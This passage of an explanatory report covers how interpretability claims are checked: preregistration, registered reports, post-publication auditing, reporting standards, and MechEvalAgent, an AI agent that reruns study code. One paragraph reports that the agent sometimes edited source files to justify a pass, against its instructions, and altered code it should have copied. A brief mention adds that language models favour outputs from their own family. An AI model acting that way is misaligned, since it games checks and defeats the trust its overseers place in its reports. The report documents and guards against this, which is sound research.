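Demonstrating a failure convincingly also takes more work than demonstrating a success. Few readers ask whether a successful probe was sensitive enough, but a careful researcher whose probe fails has to rule out a faulty test. Sion needed two further rounds of experiments to do this. The result may then be hard to publish. Smith and colleagues released theirs as informal notes because they did not think the material suited a paper. People still read the notes, and the forum's curators praised them for reporting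 negative results without overreacting to them. Shared platforms for negative results could give researchers a more regular place to publish such work.

The studies reporting preregistered failures also have limits. Sion, Merin, Richards (on the Gemma reversal) and Mahale (on conflicting circuit claims) each worked alone, and Zhu and Zhang worked as a pair. Most of these studies are preprints only weeks or months old. In the single-author studies, the same person wrote the criterion, ran the test and gave the verdict, so a mistake in the analysis could easily have gone unnoticed. Checking the results need not be expensive, since Sion's whole series used about $4 of cloud computing.

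Researchers who preregister and then publish their failures are probably unusual, so we can't infer from the share of failures in this small group how often interpretability claims fail in general. Google DeepMind's team had eight people who could catch mistakes, and their result changed the team's research priorities, but they had not fixed a criterion in advance.

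## Outside checks on whether the criteria were kept

When a researcher working alone writes the criterion, runs the test and gives the verdict, a reliable time stamp shows when the plan was written, but not whether it was sound or complete, or whether the researcher followed it. Sion's dated plan left out a competence check for the probe, and Richards's included a check that the data could not support. A second reader might have caught either problem before the test. Departures from a plan are harder to catch, because someone has to compare the plan with the code and the results.

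### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the results exist. In the first stage, according to Cambridge University Press' *FAQs for registered reports*, reviewers assess the importance of the question and the quality of the design, and the editor then rejects the plan, asks for revisions or accepts it "in principle". Acceptance in principle commits the journal to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and do the work competently. After the study, reviewers check that the researchers met these conditions, assess any deviations from the plan and judge whether the data support the conclusions.

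The journal *Cortex* introduced the modern registered report format in 2013, and most of the evidence on it comes from psychology. Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 96% of ordinary psychology articles had significant results, compared with 44% of the hypotheses in registered reports. The gap could be due to less selective reporting or to researchers using the format for riskier hypotheses.

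It is unclear whether any machine-learning conference or journal offers registered reports today, but the field has tried the idea. ML Pre-registration workshops' *The pre-registration workshop* describes a 2021 event at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where researchers submitted proposals and ran the confirmatory experiments only after acceptance. The closest current example in computing may be the 2026 registered-reports track at ICSME, a software maintenance conference, described in its *Call for Registrations*.

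An interpretability study could also be eligible as a registered report at a general journal, such as *Nature* or *Scientific Reports*. *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026) announced that *Nature* now accepts the format in every field it covers, including engineering. The journal considers comparisons of methods as well as tests of hypotheses, according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*. *Scientific Reports welcomes Registered Reports* explains that *Scientific Reports* accepts them from all disciplines in its scope.

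The format suits interpretability less well than clinical trials, where nobody can know the results before patients enrol. An interpretability researcher can often download a model and run the whole analysis before submitting the plan. *Nature* requires review before researchers access existing data, but reviewers can't verify this for a public model. They could instead add something the researcher couldn't have tested. For the truth probe, they might choose the two new topics after accepting the plan.

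Registered reports also delay studies, because researchers have to wait for the first review before they start. This is a serious drawback in a field where a new model may replace the one under study within months.

### Two peer-reviewed papers that disagreed

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary peer review needs a supplement. Its main example concerns small networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory explanations of how such networks work, and both papers had passed peer review. In 2025, a third team found that each explanation was partly right and that the two studies could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

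The reviewers of the first paper could not have spotted the conflict, because the second came out a year later. Lan and colleagues therefore want reviewing to continue after publication, on a shared platform where researchers post reproductions, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. For example, someone retested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a forum comment.

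The platform would also link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions that support it. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the platform would lower the claim's score and alert anyone following the claim. Other pages would let researchers propose guidelines, such as a test that every circuit study should run, and debate them with evidence.

Nobody has yet tried the platform with users. It would depend on careful work that currently earns people little credit, so Lan and colleagues propose public profiles that record each person's reviews and reproductions. These profiles might attract reviewers, but there is no evidence yet that they would.

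To show what an audit could catch, they imagine a study of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main plots, then notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they measure the model's score for "urgent" minus its score for "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little or no effect.

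A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives scores of 1 to "urgent", 1 to "non-urgent" and 2 to some irrelevant word. The probability of "urgent" is

e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e²) = 0.21

If patching a component lowers only the irrelevant word's score, from 2 to 0, the probability of "urgent" doubles to 0.42, but "urgent" and "non-urgent" remain equally likely.

The auditors in this example are right to object, but they choose their metric after seeing the published results. Mahale's study of circuits showed that changing the metric alone can change the conclusion, so an auditor who is free to choose the metric afterward could reject many sound claims. Auditors should also fix their criteria in advance.

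### Grading claims and checking explanations

Lan and colleagues also sketch a way to grade claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. A program based on probabilistic logic uses inputs such as the circuit's size, whether it does the task well enough and how much performance falls when the analyst removes each edge. The program then estimates how close the circuit is to minimal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cut-offs between 0.95 and 0.60 turn this number into a grade from A to E.

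They present the grades as suggestions for people to check and have not shown the grades working on a real circuit. They also don't justify the cut-offs. One way to test the scheme would be to grade circuits in networks compiled from known programs. Lan and colleagues recommend such networks elsewhere for calibrating measures of minimality.

Their other tool is simpler and already runs. It uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence on each of ten points, such as interventions, held-out data and comparison with a null. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit passed on eight points but failed on stability across random seeds and on whether the analyst had explored ties when choosing which edges to remove.

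This finds omissions quickly, but it checks only what the text contains. The toy explanation got a tick for sparsity, although the published IOI circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test. An author could also pass by adding a sentence about a badly run control. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor".

### An agent that reruns the code

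Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator that runs a study's code as well as reading its report. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It receives the plan, the report, the code and data, and a guide to the code, then works through pass-or-fail checklists in three parts:

- **Coherence:** whether the code matches the plan and the results support the conclusions.
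- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and a fresh replication gives the same results. The replicating agent can't see the report, so it can't copy the numbers, and a separate agent compares the results.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for another model, new data or a related task.

Bai and colleagues applied MechEvalAgent to 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by replicating known studies and half by investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. The tool evaluated each piece three times, and a check counted as passed only if it passed every time.

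More than 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These figures make the research sound worse than it was. Many failures were missing packages or coding errors, and the AI researchers often fixed such errors a few steps later. Others were more serious:

| Study | What the researchers reported | What MechEvalAgent found |
|---|---|---|
| How a model completes acronyms (AI) | A score of 0.66 for the circuit | A score of 0.72 on the full data; the original code used only the first 20 examples |
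| Indirect object identification (AI) | Results that "strongly" supported the hypothesis | The circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance |
| How a model handles unanswerable questions (AI) | An important circuit | Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of a random removal |
| Erasing concepts from a model (human) | Results from probes and simulated attacks | No code for either |

The acronym study shows why someone has to run the code. Its report didn't mention that the study was restricted to 20 examples, and the human evaluator missed the restriction. The full data gave a better score, so the restriction hadn't inflated the result, but readers would still have been wrong about what the study measured.

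About 23% of the outputs failed the check that the code matched the plan. This check is the most relevant to pre-specified criteria, but it works only if the plan was written before the results. For the human repositories, Bai and colleagues had to extract the plan from the finished paper, so a researcher who changed the threshold halfway through and reported only the new one would have passed.

### Was the evaluator right?

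Three of the study's authors evaluated the same outputs as MechEvalAgent with the same checklists, one person to each output. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, missed 20 and reported 51 that the human evaluators had not. The human evaluators then rated MechEvalAgent's judgements, which averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on every dimension.

Some of the 51 extra failures came from differences of interpretation. For example, the agent often marked repeated blocks of code as redundant when the human evaluators did not. If none of the 51 were real, 43% of the agent's reported failures would be false alarms. The true share is probably much lower, given the ratings, but those ratings came from people who had helped build the system. Ratings from independent evaluators who didn't know which judgements came from the agent would be better evidence.

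Running the code improved the evaluations. The full system agreed with the human evaluators more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Since every check is pass or fail, random guessing would have given about 50%. These versions gave too many failing marks, so a tool that only reads a paper can be too harsh as well as easy to fool.

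In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes changed code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked changes with version control. A venue using such an agent would need to do the same.

### What reporting rules require

Reporting rules require less work from outsiders because the researchers do most of it themselves. The rule closest to a pre-specified criterion comes from outside interpretability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI companies should report tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One requires the company to state what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the company must also say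 whether it had preregistered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party.

STREAM measures how clearly a company reports its tests, not how good they are, so a company can get full credit by saying that it preregistered nothing. Even so, readers learn from the answer how much freedom the company had. Giving the plan to a third party is also useful when it is too sensitive to publish. In one example by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional company gives its conditions for a higher risk rating to the UK and US governments' AI institutes before testing begins. The institutes could later confirm the date and contents.

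The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers methods that score the parts of an input, such as saliency maps. Three of its ten items concern evidence. Under these items, researchers should report at least one randomization test, at least one score each for faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that apply to their case. But the checklist sets no thresholds and has no rule that researchers choose the scores in advance, so someone could try five stability scores and report the best.

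It also shows how easily people can fill in a checklist without meeting it. One of its two model answers, about a credit-risk model, gives a faithfulness score but no stability score, although the item requires both.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) contains a simpler checklist of five points, including whether any experiment could refute the main claim. Even basic questions like this might help, since 23.5% of the 34 researchers and practitioners in the paper's survey who had used explanation methods had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

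| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Reviewers approve the plan, then check that the researchers followed it | Researchers who choose the format |
| STREAM | What would have changed the conclusion, and whether this was preregistered | Nobody; a voluntary standard |
| Feature-attribution checklist | A randomization test, faithfulness and stability scores, and known failure modes | Nobody; a proposal |
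| Five-point checklist | Claims that an experiment could refute, among other things | Nobody; a proposal |
| Shared review platform | Continuing review, with guidelines that the community can revise | Nobody; an untested proposal |

None of these rules requires an interpretability researcher to fix a criterion in advance or let anyone else check it. Laws such as the EU AI Act do bind companies, but Lan and colleagues note that these laws require transparency without specifying how to achieve it.

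### The cost of checking

Human evaluators in Bai and colleagues' study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each output, and often more than 3.35 hours on a human-written repository. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. Spending 2.2 hours on each would take about 47,000 hours, on top of ordinary reviewing. A conference could instead check a random 5%, which would take about 2,400 hours and still give every author a reason to keep the code and plan in order.

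MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to evaluate AI-generated research and about an hour to evaluate human repositories. But AI reviewers may share the errors of the AI systems that did the research. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that language models recognize answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. MechEvalAgent missed 23% of the failures that people found. Adding a second AI reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to about 5% if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but wouldn't reduce it at all if they missed the same failures. Bai and colleagues used a single AI system as the evaluator, so their study can't show how much two reviewers' errors would overlap.

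A rerun also repeats any mistake in the data. If some of the truth probe's topic B labels were wrong, an agent that ran the same script on the same file would get the same accuracy and report a successful reproduction.

For a single study, a colleague can do much of this work. After the researcher freezes the plan and the probe, the colleague could choose the two new topics, collect and label 400 statements for each, run the frozen script once, and compare the written conclusion with the plan. Labelling would take the most time, but someone has to do it anyway.
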